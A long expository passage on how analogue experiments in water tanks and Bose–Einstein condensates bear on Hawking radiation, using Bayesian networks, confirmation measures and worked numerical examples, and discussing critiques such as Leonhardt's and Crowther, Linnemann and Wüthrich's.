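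Two negative differences multiply to give a positive gain. A clear sky makes rain less likely, and rain makes a picnic less likely, so a clear sky makes a picnic more likely. *Transitivity and partial screening off* states that under screening off, confirmation is transitive and disconfirmation is not. In the black hole case, the claim that the semi-classical model is *inadequate* has a probability of 0.1 if X is true and 0.7 if X is false, so its link strength is −0.6. A failed experiment lowers the credence in X and therefore raises the credence in this claim, from 0.34 to 0.49.

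### Differences and ratios

So far the gain has been the difference between two probabilities, the measure Dardashti and colleagues use. Other Bayesians prefer ratios. The probability ratio is P(M given E) / P(M), which in the worked example is 0.727 / 0.66, or 1.10. The Bayes factor for M is the number by which E multiplies the odds on M, and it equals the likelihood ratio, P(E given M) / P(E given not-M). In the example, the odds rise from 0.66/0.34 (1.94) to 0.727/0.273 (2.66), so the Bayes factor is about 1.37.

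The same positive result gives different figures for each statement in the network:

| Statement | Credence before | Credence after | Difference | Probability ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the fluid model is adequate | 0.740 | 0.962 | 0.222 | 1.30 | 9.00 |
| X: the linking assumption holds | 0.600 | 0.711 | 0.111 | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| M: the black hole model is adequate | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.067 | 1.10 | 1.37 |

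An experiment's likelihood ratio depends on which statement it is calculated for. The ratio of 1.64 is α/β, the ratio for X, and the ratio for M must be lower. If M is true, X is probably true as well (with probability 0.82), so P(E given M) is a weighted average of α and β, which comes to 0.76. If M is false, X is probably false, and P(E given not-M) is a different weighted average of α and β, 0.56. Both averages lie between α (0.82) and β (0.50), so they are closer together than α and β are, and their ratio is smaller.

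Roche and Shogenji, in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that evidence confirms each later statement in a chain less than the one before it, provided that each statement screens off the one before it from the one after it and none logically entails its neighbour. The result holds on all thirteen measures of confirmation they list from the literature. The proof's only assumption about the measure is that the evidence confirms one hypothesis more than a rival if the hypothesis makes the evidence more likely than the rival does, and its negation makes the evidence less likely than the rival's negation does. So no measure that meets this condition will make the phonons better evidence about the black hole than about X, or better evidence about X than about the fluid.

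The choice does matter when people compare results that start from different credences. Take three invented experiments, each on a different claim:

| Credence before | Credence after | Difference | Probability ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11.0 |

A different case scores highest on each measure. The difference equals the starting credence × (the probability ratio − 1), so a claim that starts at 0.01 can triple in probability and gain only 0.02. Joyce (2003), in *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem*, states the general rule that if the probability ratio stays fixed, the difference grows in proportion to the starting credence. A claim that starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.10 and have a probability ratio of at most about 1.11, however strong the evidence is, but the Bayes factor has no upper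 limit.

The probability ratio and the odds ratio (another name for the Bayes factor) can give sharply different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* has an example in which a student's passing is evidence that the student has taken geometry and also that the student has taken algebra. Passing is slightly better evidence for geometry by the probability ratio, but far better evidence for algebra by the odds ratio, which is 106.2 for algebra and 2.16 for geometry. The odds ratio takes into account that 44% of students without geometry still pass, while only 0.7% of students without algebra do.

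If one person compares two positive results as evidence for the same claim, from the same starting credence, these three measures always agree, because each rises with the final credence. Some other measures can still disagree. One of the thirteen that Roche and Shogenji list is P(M given E) − P(M given not-E), the difference between the credence after a success and the credence after a failure. In the worked example it is 0.727 − 0.510, or 0.216 when calculated from unrounded values. An experiment with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 will probably fail. A success would raise the credence in M by 0.09, more than the 0.067 of the worked example, but a failure would lower it by less than 0.02, so the difference is only 0.107. The gain Δ is the right figure for judging a result that is already in, but for choosing between experiments not yet run, it leaves out how much a failure would change the credence.

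People sometimes report a Bayes factor to keep their own prior opinions out of a result. This works for X, since anyone who accepts the four laboratory inputs gets α/β = 1.64 whatever their x. But the Bayes factor for M depends on x, because the averages in P(E given M) and P(E given not-M) do. A physicist who starts with x at 0.1 and otherwise agrees with the worked example gets a Bayes factor for M of 1.15 instead of 1.37. A useful report therefore includes α/β, the credences in M before and after the experiment, and the values of x, m1 and m0 that produced them.

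### Consistency and truth

Dardashti and colleagues say that Theorem 1 shows the "internal consistency" of the earlier informal argument for confirmation by analogue experiments but does not validate it. Someone can hold all the required credences without contradiction, and anyone who does must become more confident in M on learning E. A critic who denies that the phonons are any evidence about black holes therefore has to reject the network or one of the inequalities.

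The theorem also covers only increases in credence. Roche and Shogenji prove that confirmation in the stronger sense of making a claim probable enough to accept doesn't carry over, even with perfect screening off. Suppose you accept claims once they pass 0.70, and change the worked example so that m1 is 0.75 and m0 is 0.10. The experiment raises your credence in X from 0.60 to 0.71, which is enough for you to accept it. If you were certain of X, your credence in M would be 0.75, and you would accept M too. But the experiment raises your credence in M only from 0.49 to 0.56, so if you accepted X because of the phonon evidence and then reasoned as if X were certain, you would wrongly accept M.

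Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich object in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) that the argument begs the question. In their view, drawing an arrow from X to M and setting m1 above m0 already assumes that black holes probably belong with the systems that X describes, which the experiment was supposed to help establish. They grant that this assumption is weaker than assuming that black holes radiate. It is even compatible with thinking that black holes almost certainly don't radiate, since m1 could be 0.02 and m0 0.01, so the argument does not assume its conclusion. The objection still has force because the experiment cannot change m1 or m0. By screening off, P(M given X and E) is still m1, and P(M given not-X and E) is still m0. Any error in the link strength therefore carries over into the result, and no laboratory outcome would reveal it.

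They also draw a comparison with consciousness. A functionalist gives a credence of 0.75 to the thesis that any system with the right functional design is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans, and each observation supposedly raises their credence that some very different system, such as the population of China as a whole, is conscious. The dualist objects that observing humans is irrelevant to that question. The formula is consistent with this objection. If the dualist expects humans to be conscious whether or not the thesis is true, then α = β, and Δ is zero however many humans are observed. Δ is also zero for a physicist who expects thermal phonons in a condensate whether or not X is true, however large that physicist's link strength is.

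## Assigning the laboratory probabilities and choosing a system to test

How much a positive result raises the credence in X depends on four judgements about the laboratory: e1 and e0 for the measurement, and a1 and a0 for the fluid model. Readers can get some idea of e1 from a careful experimental paper. The chance of a false positive, e0, takes more work to estimate because it depends on what else could have produced the signal, which critics usually discuss more than the experimenters do.

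### Stimulated and spontaneous emission

In Hawking's calculation, the horizon turns fluctuations of the quantum vacuum into pairs of particles, one of which escapes while its partner falls in. This is called spontaneous emission because nothing has to fall on the horizon to trigger it. In stimulated emission, an experimenter sends a wave towards a horizon and measures what comes back. This works even in a classical fluid such as water.

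The same two numbers describe both. When a wave of angular frequency ω meets the horizon, it turns into a "positive" wave of strength p and a "negative" wave of strength n, where the negative wave corresponds to the infalling partner. A conservation law fixes p − n = 1 for one unit of incoming wave. Hawking's theory adds that

n/p = e^(−ħω/kT),

and solving the two equations gives n = 1/(e^(ħω/kT) − 1), which is Hawking's thermal formula for spontaneous emission. So a team that measures n/p with ordinary waves can work out the spectrum that the horizon would emit from the vacuum, if quantum theory applies to it.

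The two kinds of experiment therefore test different hypotheses. X is a claim about the spectrum, and a stimulated experiment can test whether short-wavelength physics disrupts it, but not whether vacuum fluctuations trigger the process. To test the role of vacuum fluctuations, a team has to detect spontaneous emission and show that heat or some other classical disturbance did not trigger it.

### Waves in a water tank

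*Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (Weinfurtner, Tedford and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known stimulated test, run in Vancouver by a team that included Unruh. Water ran through a flume 6.2 metres long and 15 centimetres wide, and sped up over an obstacle shaped like an aircraft wing. A moving mesh sent long waves, about 2 millimetres high, upstream. Near the obstacle the current became too fast for the waves to advance, and they turned into two kinds of short wave, which the water swept back downstream.

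Since the waves could not enter the fast region, the flow imitates a white hole, which is a black hole run backwards in time. *Has Hawking radiation been measured?* (2014), Unruh's own discussion of the test, argues that the reversal makes no difference to the physics because the underlying laws are symmetric in time.

The team tried nine frequencies between 0.02 and 0.67 hertz. The logarithm of n/p fell linearly as the frequency rose, as the thermal formula requires. The fitted line corresponds to a temperature of 5 × 10⁻¹² kelvin, with n/p dropping from about 0.83 at the lowest frequency to about 0.002 at the highest. To check whether the waves were distorting one another, the team repeated the runs with waves 50% larger, and the outgoing waves grew in proportion. A later paper, *Classical aspects of Hawking radiation verified in analogue gravity experiment* (Weinfurtner, Tedford and colleagues,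 2013), describes the outgoing pairs as classically correlated.

The team acknowledged in its first paper that the waves did not turn back at a horizon of the kind that the usual derivation of the temperature needs. The predicted temperature was therefore uncertain, although rough estimates had the same order of magnitude as the measured one. Belgiorno, Cacciatori and Viganò (2026) report in *Analogue Gravity* that later analyses found no horizon in the flow at all. Their calculation, for a simplified model, shows that a flow which never quite reaches the speed of the waves can still create pairs. The spectrum is not thermal, because the number of pairs shrinks towards zero at very low frequencies, where a thermal spectrum would grow without limit. But one can still assign the spectrum an effective temperature, so pairs and a fitted temperature are not enough to establish a horizon.

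If A includes the claim that the flow has a horizon, then A was false in Vancouver and the effect appeared anyway. Entering "A is false" into the worked example's network would cut the credence in X from 0.60 to 0.23. That would be a mistake, because the horizon was missing due to the water being too slow, which has no bearing on X. The credence in X should stay where it was, as it would if a laser had broken. Anyone who wants to keep the result as evidence has to restate A to cover flows without a horizon, and then explain why X matters for those flows.

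### Phonons in a condensate

*Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement* (Steinhauer 2015) describes the experiment that the Technion announced the following August. One laser beam held a thread of rubidium atoms, and the sharp edge of a second beam swept along it. The edge was a sonic horizon because the atoms crossed from slower to faster than sound there. Relative to the edge, they approached at 0.24 millimetres per second, less than half the local speed of sound, and moved away on the other side at 1.02 millimetres per second, four times the local speed of sound.

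Steinhauer sent no waves in. He ran the experiment 4,600 times over six days, photographed the atoms each time, and compared the density fluctuations at every pair of points. If phonons leave the horizon in pairs, the fluctuations on the two sides should match at points that the partners reach at the same moment. Steinhauer found a band of such correlations running outwards from the horizon. He also estimated the number of phonons outside the horizon and concluded that the high-energy pairs were entangled, which means more strongly correlated than classical waves can be. Thébault explains that physicists look for entanglement as the sign of specifically quantum Hawking radiation.

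The fitted temperature was 1.2 nanokelvin. At low energies the pairs were not entangled. Either they were less correlated than the theory predicts, or there were too few of them by a factor of about 3.6. Steinhauer suggested that the slow waves had not had time to form.

Whether the experimenters observed E depends on how strictly E is defined. A strict definition might require a thermal spectrum at all energies, and a loose one only a band of roughly the right shape. A sound experiment will often fail the strict test, so suppose e1 = 0.5 and e0 = 0.02 for that test, and e1 = 0.95 and e0 = 0.3 for the loose one. With the other inputs of the worked example, passing the strict test raises the credence in M by 0.074, while passing the loose test raises it by only 0.048. The definition has to be chosen before the data are seen, and anyone who relaxes it after seeing the low-energy shortfall has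 to use the loose test's probabilities.

### Turning an objection into a false-positive rate

Ulf Leonhardt, a physicist who works on optical analogues, went through Steinhauer's data in detail. Leonhardt (2016), in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation*, makes several points that bear on e0:

- Anything that starts at the horizon and travels at the speed of sound draws the same band, whether or not it is Hawking radiation.
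- Steinhauer analysed the part of the data where the theory predicted a signal and did not show how strong the rest was, so readers could not compare signal with background.
- The test for entanglement assumed equal numbers of phonons on the two sides of the horizon, which is part of Hawking's prediction.
- The data show correlations at wavelengths where Steinhauer found no phonons, which is impossible unless the uncertainties are larger than they look. Leonhardt calculates that realistic uncertainties reduce the confidence in entanglement from 5.7 standard deviations to about one.

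Steinhauer disputes the treatment of the uncertainties in a published reply, but readers can use the dispute to estimate e0 without settling it. They can list the ways in which the fluid model could fail and judge how likely each one is to produce the signal anyway. Suppose that, if the model is inadequate, there is an even chance that some other disturbance leaves the horizon. Suppose also that the analysis would misclassify such a disturbance as Hawking radiation half the time, and that without one the chance of a false alarm is 0.1. Then e0 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, three times the value in the worked example. The table shows how larger values of e0 change the gain when everything else stays the same.

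| e0 | α | β | α/β | Gain in credence in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.014 |

The field's record is a reason not to set e0 very low. Leonhardt recalls that the first claimed observation, with intense light pulses, turned out to be inconsistent with theory, and that it is still unclear what caused the signal. The water-tank experiment then turned out not to have had a horizon. In 2014 Steinhauer reported a "black-hole laser", a condensate with two horizons that amplify the radiation between them, but other physicists attributed the signal to an ordinary instability of the flow, which Steinhauer disputes. *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) still lists among the open questions a rival mechanism, the Bogoliubov–Cherenkov–Landau effect, in which a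 fluid sheds waves as it flows past an obstacle faster than sound.

Steinhauer's group answered some of the criticism with a better experiment. In *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*, Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) describe repeating the measurement 7,400 times with about 8,000 atoms. Leonhardt had complained that nobody had measured the gradient at the horizon, so there was no predicted temperature to compare with the fitted one. The team calculated the gradient from the density of the atoms and the speed of sound, which gave a predicted temperature of 0.35 nanokelvin. The thermal spectrum for that temperature closely matched the measured correlations, with no adjustable parameters. Leonhardt had also worried that waves travelling with the flow might contaminate the signal, but the team found correlations between Hawking phonons and their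 partners and none with those waves.

Both improvements should lower e0 for the claim that the radiation is thermal at Hawking's temperature. A stray disturbance might produce a band, but that band would be unlikely to have the predicted strength at every wavelength. The team argues that "not many sources of such correlations come to mind", but the history of the field is a reason to discount this kind of judgement a little.

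### Is the radiation quantum?

The 2018 experiment leaves the probability of the quantum hypothesis roughly unchanged, because the team compared the correlations with a thermal prediction and did not repeat the test for entanglement. Finke, Jain and Weinfurtner (2016), in *On the observation of nonclassical excitations in Bose-Einstein condensates*, give a reason to doubt that kind of test. They varied the strength of the forces between atoms in a uniform condensate and calculated the resulting fluctuations twice, once with quantum theory and once with a classical wave equation that included some initial heat but no vacuum fluctuations.

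Physicists had borrowed several tests for quantum behaviour from optics. One checks whether the numbers of excitations in two paired modes differ by less than independent random counts would. In optics, passing such a test can rule out classical waves, because a detector absorbs photons one at a time. But Finke and colleagues found that the classical condensate could pass it too, and could also pass the indirect method on which Steinhauer's work relies, which uses only pictures of the density. They conclude that experimenters need to measure at least two quantities that cannot both be known exactly at once, according to quantum theory, such as the density and phase of the condensate.

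Their model shows that a positive result on these tests is weaker evidence than it appears, although the model has no horizon and so does not provide a classical explanation of Steinhauer's band. Steinhauer acknowledges that he measured only density, and that inferring entanglement from those measurements requires assuming that phonons of different frequencies are uncorrelated. Leonhardt describes a real experiment in water that raises the same worry. Slight turbulence took the place of the vacuum, and correlated Hawking waves appeared in a fluid that cannot show entanglement.

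So one measurement needs two values of e0. Let Q be the hypothesis that vacuum fluctuations set off the radiation. A classical disturbance that the horizon converts into a thermal spectrum is a false positive for Q but a true positive for the thermal hypothesis, which is that the horizon produces a thermal spectrum. Someone might reasonably set e0 at 0.1 for the thermal hypothesis and 0.5 for Q. Steinhauer has evidence that lowers the figure for Q, notably a measured temperature well below the 2.7 nanokelvin at which heat would have destroyed the entanglement.

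Newer work has not settled the question. *Observation of stationary spontaneous Hawking radiation* (2019), from Steinhauer's group, reported that the emission from the condensate is steady. *Spontaneous Hawking Radiation from Dynamical Black-Hole Formation in Quantum Spin Systems* (October 2026) still described the interpretation of the condensate experiments as "under discussion". *Benasque Lectures on Gaussian Bosonic Systems and Analogue Gravity* (2025) treats how to observe the entanglement under realistic laboratory conditions as an open question.

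The most recent progress is in optics and electronics. *Dissipative Effects in Transmission Line Analogues of Hawking Radiation* (2026) lists a chain of ten superconducting qubits that acted as an analogue black hole, signs of Hawking radiation from light pulses in an optical fibre, and a fibre experiment in which a single photon stimulated the emission of a single Hawking photon. The last experiment used a quantum input, which was not possible with water waves, but the emission was still stimulated. According to *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (2026), nearly all the main optical experiments so far have been stimulated and classical, and measuring spontaneous radiation directly is a primary goal. *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue* (2026) also studies stimulated radiation. These results can provide evidence about X, but little about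 Q.

### How likely is the fluid model to be adequate?

Better measurements can increase the gain only up to a limit set by a1 and a0. With a perfect experiment (e1 = 1 and e0 = 0), α equals a1 and β equals a0. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for X would then be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the gain would rise only from 0.067 to 0.078.

Setting a1 requires asking what else could go wrong if X is true. Field (2021), in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity*, lists eight conditions that a fluid must meet before Unruh's equations apply to it. For example, the fluid must have no viscosity or swirl, and its density must depend only on pressure. Field finds that real experiments meet these conditions very rarely, if ever. This does not make a1 tiny, because A only requires the model to describe the observable behaviour correctly, and it may still do so when a condition is slightly violated.

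One of the eight conditions, that sound travels at the same speed at all wavelengths, concerns the short-wavelength physics that X is about, which leaves seven. If each of the seven has a 98% chance of causing no trouble, independently of the others, a1 is about 0.87. If each has a 95% chance, a1 is about 0.70.

For a0, suppose instead that no general reason protects the Hawking spectrum from short-wavelength physics. The model may still be adequate for this particular fluid. Dardashti and colleagues assume that the trans-Planckian problem keeps confidence in each individual system fairly low. That assumption is hard to defend for condensates, because the microscopic theory of condensates, developed by the physicist Nikolay Bogoliubov, covers waves both longer and shorter than the healing length, and theorists have used it to calculate the emission. Muñoz de Nova and colleagues report that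 one study of the earlier apparatus concluded that the spectrum should be accurately thermal, with a temperature within 10% of Hawking's formula. The team then deliberately made its horizon cold enough for the formula to hold, and says that earlier work had predicted the results.

Trusting those calculations weakens the test of X. Raising a0 from 0.5 to 0.85 reduces the gain in the worked example to 0.007.

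### Does a less familiar system teach more?

Dardashti and colleagues generalise this thought in their Theorem 3, which states that Δ falls as P(A) rises if x is above 1/2 and the three differences m1 − m0, a1 − a0 and e1 − e0 are positive. The surer we are of the source model, the less we learn about the target from a positive result. Physicists understand condensates better than superfluid helium-3, a liquid that flows without friction at very low temperatures. Dardashti and colleagues therefore conclude that, other things being equal, we should learn more about black holes from an experiment on helium-3 than from one on a condensate.

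The theorem is not true in general. P(A) is not one of the seven inputs. It equals x·a1 + (1 − x)·a0, so it can rise in several ways, and they affect the gain differently. Here are four ways to raise it from 0.74 to 0.80 in the worked example:

| Change | a1 | a0 | x | Gain after a success | Loss after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, P(A) = 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
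| Raise a1 only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.222 |
| Raise a0 only | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| Raise a1 and a0 equally | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.062 | 0.177 |
| Raise x only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.138 |

Raising a1 makes the gain larger, although every condition of the theorem holds. If the fluid model is certain to work when X is true, it can fail only if X is false, so the experiment is a cleaner test of X.

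The mistake is in the proof. The appendix differentiates Δ with respect to a1, a0 and x, converts each result into a rate per unit of P(A), and adds the three rates together. Writing K for (m1 − m0)(e1 − e0), the correct rates are:

- through a1: K(1 − x)β / P(E)²
- through a0: −Kxα / P(E)²
- through x: −K[x²α − (1 − x)²β] / P(E)²

In the worked example these rates are +0.20, −0.49 and −0.22, which sum to −0.51. Each rate describes a change in one input while the other two stay fixed. Adding them describes all three inputs rising together, each by enough to raise P(A) by the same amount, so P(A) rises by three times the amount that the proof assumes. The negative sum is correct for that mixture of changes, but it does not determine the result for any other. The rate through a1, for instance, is positive for any β above zero.

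The appendix also contains a smaller slip. In the derivative for a0, it subtracts (1 − x)(a1 − a0)(e1 − e0) from P(E) inside a bracket where it should add it. With the right sign the bracket reduces to α. The printed version gives a rate through a0 of −0.34 in the worked example instead of −0.49, so the direction is right but the size is not. The corrected sum is

−K[x(1 + x)α − (1 − x)(2 − x)β] / P(E)²,

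which is still negative whenever x is above 1/2. Correcting the slip therefore does not rescue the theorem, and the slip is not what undermines it.

A narrower claim does survive. Confidence in the source model that holds whether or not X is true makes a positive result weaker evidence about the target. To see why, hold x and the other inputs fixed and write the gain as

Δ = x(1 − x)K(a1 − a0) / [e0 + (e1 − e0)P(A)].

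If a1 and a0 rise by the same amount, the numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, so the gain shrinks. If only a0 rises, the gain also shrinks, because the numerator falls while the denominator grows.

When a1 and a0 rise equally, however, a success changes the credence less, but a failure changes it more. The expected size of the change is 2x(1 − x)K(a1 − a0), which does not depend on P(A) if the gap between a1 and a0 is fixed. Raising a0 alone narrows the gap, so both outcomes change the credence less. Someone choosing an experiment should therefore look for a large gap between a1 and a0 rather than for a poorly understood fluid as such.

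Dardashti and colleagues are right to prefer helium-3 to a condensate if the extra confidence in the condensate comes from calculations that already cover the short waves, because that confidence raises a0. If it comes instead from good control of heat, turbulence and stray currents, it mostly raises a1 and counts in favour of the condensate. Such control also improves e1 and e0. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) note in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* that physicists favour condensates because their stability at low temperatures helps to separate the radiation from turbulence.

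The ranking can easily change with how hard each system is to measure. In an invented example, the condensate has a1 = 0.95 and a0 = 0.70, and helium-3 has a1 = 0.75 and a0 = 0.45. If both experiments have e1 = 0.9 and e0 = 0.1, the gain is 0.037 from the condensate and 0.057 from helium-3. But if helium-3 is harder to measure, so that its e1 is 0.7 and its e0 is 0.3, its gain drops to 0.031 and the condensate is the better choice.

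## Justifying the link between the laboratory and the target

The laboratory inputs determine how strongly a positive result supports X. How much the result also supports the claim about the black hole depends on m1 and m0, which experiments on a fluid cannot determine. The worked example sets x at 0.6, m1 at 0.9 and m0 at 0.3. Defending values like these requires a reason to think that the claims about the fluid and the black hole tend to be true or false together.

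Where that reason is needed depends on how one reads X. If X is about black holes as well as fluids, m1 > m0 is nearly automatic, because a model that ignores short waves is more likely to be right if short waves make no difference. But it is then no longer obvious why favourable results in a fluid should be evidence for X. If X is only about laboratory systems, the fluid is clearly relevant to X, but m1 > m0 needs an argument. Both readings therefore leave a gap, which physicists mainly try to close with a universality argument.

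### Unruh and Schützhold's calculation

In *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* (2005), Unruh and Schützhold asked what happens to Hawking's result if very short waves obey different laws. They put the difference into the dispersion relation, the rule that connects a wave's frequency ω with its wavenumber k, which is larger for shorter waves. In units where the speed of light (or of sound) is 1, the usual rule is ω² = k², and waves of every length travel at the same speed. Unruh and Schützhold used

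ω² = k² − F(k),

where ω is the frequency for someone who falls with space, or drifts with the fluid. F is negligible for long waves and matters only near a cut-off, which is around the Planck length for spacetime and around the distance between atoms for a fluid. They left the exact form of F open. In the main case, they required that one can write F as a power series, that short waves are slower than long ones and stay clearly slower however short they get, and that the black hole is very large compared with the cut-off length.

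Without F, an outgoing Hawking wave traced back in time gets ever closer to the horizon, and its wavelength shrinks without limit. With F, the wave slows down as it shortens, until it is slower than the inward flow, so the flow must have carried it in from outside. The wave started out very short, drifted in to the horizon, and turned there into a long wave that escaped.

Two short waves contribute to each escaping wave. For a falling observer, one has positive frequency (with strength α) and the other has negative frequency (with strength β). Their wavenumbers are k and −k. The solution of the wave equation contains the factor s^(−iω/κ), where s is ik for one wave and −ik for the other. When we divide one by the other, k cancels, and with it the influence of F. What remains is

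|β|/|α| = e^(−πω/κ).

The square of this is Hawking's value for the ratio n/p, which the Vancouver team measured in its water tank. The thermal formula follows from it in the same way. To lowest order, every F that meets the requirements leads to the same radiation.

The result also holds if short waves travel faster than long ones, as they do in a Bose–Einstein condensate, provided that the short waves start out undisturbed. These waves come from inside the horizon. In the laboratory, this region is just another part of the gas, but in a black hole the waves come ultimately from the singularity, where known physics breaks down, and Unruh and Schützhold see no obvious reason why they should start out undisturbed.

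### Conditions for the radiation to survive

Unruh and Schützhold then looked for more general conditions that would protect the radiation from unknown short-distance physics. They propose three:

- Freely falling frame: if the short-distance physics singles out one state of motion as special, it is that of an observer falling freely into the hole, and not that of an observer at rest relative to it. In a fluid, this means moving with the flow and not with the walls of the pipe.
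- Ground state: the short waves start in their state of lowest energy, as a falling observer would define it.
- Slow evolution: the waves' surroundings change slowly compared with the short-distance physics, so nothing shakes the waves out of their ground state.

They also assume that waves travel in the ordinary way, without creating particles, everywhere except near the horizon.

If all this holds, the waves are still in their ground state when they reach ordinary wavelengths, and a falling observer notices nothing unusual near the horizon. *Ultra-cold atoms as quantum simulators for relativistic phenomena* (2025) uses a pair of coupled oscillators to explain why a distant observer nevertheless detects thermal radiation. The oscillators are entangled in their joint ground state. Each settles into its own ground state if the coupling fades slowly, but if it stops suddenly, they keep some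 of the entanglement and neither ends up in its ground state. A horizon similarly splits a wave in two, at a rate that depends on the surface gravity, and the half that escapes looks thermal on its own.

Hawking's prediction depends on the state of the field just outside the horizon. *Introduction to Quantum Fields in Curved Spacetime and the Hawking Effect* reduces the trans-Planckian problem to whether a falling observer's vacuum arises there. If it does not, there may be no radiation. In the Boulware state, for example, observers who hover at a fixed distance from the hole see empty space, and nothing flows out. This state is well defined everywhere outside the hole but singular at the horizon, so a falling observer would notice something wrong.

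The physicist Joseph Polchinski argued that the waves should be in their ground state because the history of a large black hole can be divided into successive moments so that the geometry hardly changes from one to the next, and slow changes should not excite high-energy waves. Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018), in *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, answer that this reasoning assumes the waves are in their ground state to begin with, which is the point at issue. Many physicists in Harlow's field expect the smooth horizon to fail, and so in effect deny the ground-state condition.

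### How the conditions can fail

Unruh and Schützhold also constructed cases in which Hawking's result fails. In one, something at rest relative to the hole drains energy from the short waves. This would only damp the waves far from any hole, but near the horizon it makes some of them grow, by the same mechanism that lets wind raise waves on water. They can have enough time to grow before they escape. The growth changes the ratio of β to α, so the spectrum is no longer thermal. For particles such as electrons, where each state is either empty or full, a suitable mixture of empty and full states would even cancel the radiation altogether.

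In another case, the dispersion relation is ω² = sin²k + m², with m small. Because sin k returns to zero at k = π, 2π and so on, some extremely short waves have as little energy as long ones. Gentle changes far from the hole can excite these waves before they fall towards the horizon.

Unruh and Schützhold write that their counter-examples "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial", and that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". They argue that if the assumptions hold for black holes, then so does X. Getting a value of x from this conditional requires an estimate of how likely the assumptions are. If each of the four has a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, they all hold with probability 0.41. If the radiation also has a 0.3 chance of occurring when at least one fails, x is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 0.59. The worked example's value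 of 0.6 is therefore possible, but the 0.8s are guesses, and someone who prefers 0.6 for each assumption gets an x of only 0.39.

*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* raises the further difficulty that spacetime may lack a special frame. A fluid has one, the frame that moves with its atoms. In spacetime, a special frame at short distances would break Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion. Experiments have made such a breakdown look unlikely, except under strict conditions. If spacetime has no special frame, Unruh and Schützhold's explanation of why the atoms do not affect the phonon spectrum may have no counterpart in gravity.

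### A comparison with magnets

Universality arguments have worked very well elsewhere in physics. Near certain critical points, magnets and fluids follow the same power laws with the same exponents, although their microscopic structures differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson developed a method that explains why. It averages over the shortest-wavelength fluctuations, rescales what is left, and repeats. The effect of most microscopic details shrinks towards zero as the steps are repeated, so systems with the same number of dimensions and the same symmetries end up with the same description.

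Gryb and colleagues point out that this single piece of mathematics does two jobs. It shows that unknown details within one kind of system make no difference, which they call robustness. It also shows that differences between kinds of system make no difference, which they call universality. They find no argument for Hawking radiation that does both jobs well. Their ratings are roughly as follows:

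| Argument | Robustness | Universality | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's, for critical points | High | High | High |
| From the Unruh effect | Low | Somewhat higher | Low |
| From the symmetries of the horizon | Moderate | Low | Low |
| From altered dispersion relations | Low for black holes | High | High |

The Unruh effect is the prediction that an accelerating detector in empty space registers heat. A detector hovering just above a horizon is locally like an accelerating one, so it should register heat too. But almost all the radiation that reaches a distant observer comes from waves that were still beyond the Planck scale near the horizon, and the argument does not cover those waves.

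Symmetry arguments allow for a wide range of short-distance physics, as long as the horizon remains smooth and sharply located even at the highest energies. Theorists have worked out these arguments only for idealised black holes, leaving out evaporation and the radiation's effect on the hole.

Unruh and Schützhold's argument belongs in the last row. It applies to a very wide range of systems, and the departures from ω² = k² that it allows fit the known physics of the laboratory fluids. For black holes, they cover only a small part of what is possible. For example, space might have a different number of dimensions at short distances, and then k might be undefined. The argument also covers only the average number of particles, not the other measurable properties of the radiation.

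Gryb and colleagues conclude that none of the available arguments is entirely convincing. This is a significant concession, because Thébault also co-wrote the Bayesian analysis. The conclusion also bears directly on m1 and m0, since the argument that covers both fluids and black holes is much weaker for black holes.

### Does the inference assume its conclusion?

In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich raise an objection more basic than doubts about any particular universality argument. They argue that anyone who infers black hole radiation from a fluid has already assumed that the modelling framework, quantum field theory on a curved background, applies to black holes. In their view, analogue experiments can confirm only that anything the framework accurately describes will radiate, and cannot confirm that actual black holes radiate because they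 cannot show that black holes fit the framework.

Other evidence for the framework is thin. Light bends around the Sun as the framework implies, but many other theories could imply the same. Astronomers have also confirmed a prediction the framework leads to about slight differences in density in the early universe, but that prediction depends on inflation, a disputed theory that the universe expanded extremely fast at the start. String gas cosmology, a rival to inflation, makes the same prediction, as far as anyone can currently measure, without using the framework. Observing Hawking radiation from a black hole would test the framework much more directly.

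Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that the argument is not circular in any damaging sense. If its premises included its conclusion, it would be deductive, but it is inductive. Like every inductive argument, it does require a starting credence above zero, in this case in M. Someone who has seen a white raven, for example, has zero credence that all ravens are black, and seeing more black ones will not raise it.

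Evans and Thébault think the critics' real worry is whether one can reliably infer both from one type of system to another and from systems physicists can reach to one they cannot. Evans and Thébault answer that physicists can support each step separately. Physicists can observe an effect in one type of system, predict it in another, and check the prediction. They also have well-supported theories about places nobody can reach, such as the core of the Sun. If both steps are legitimate on their own, Evans and Thébault see no reason to forbid taking them together.

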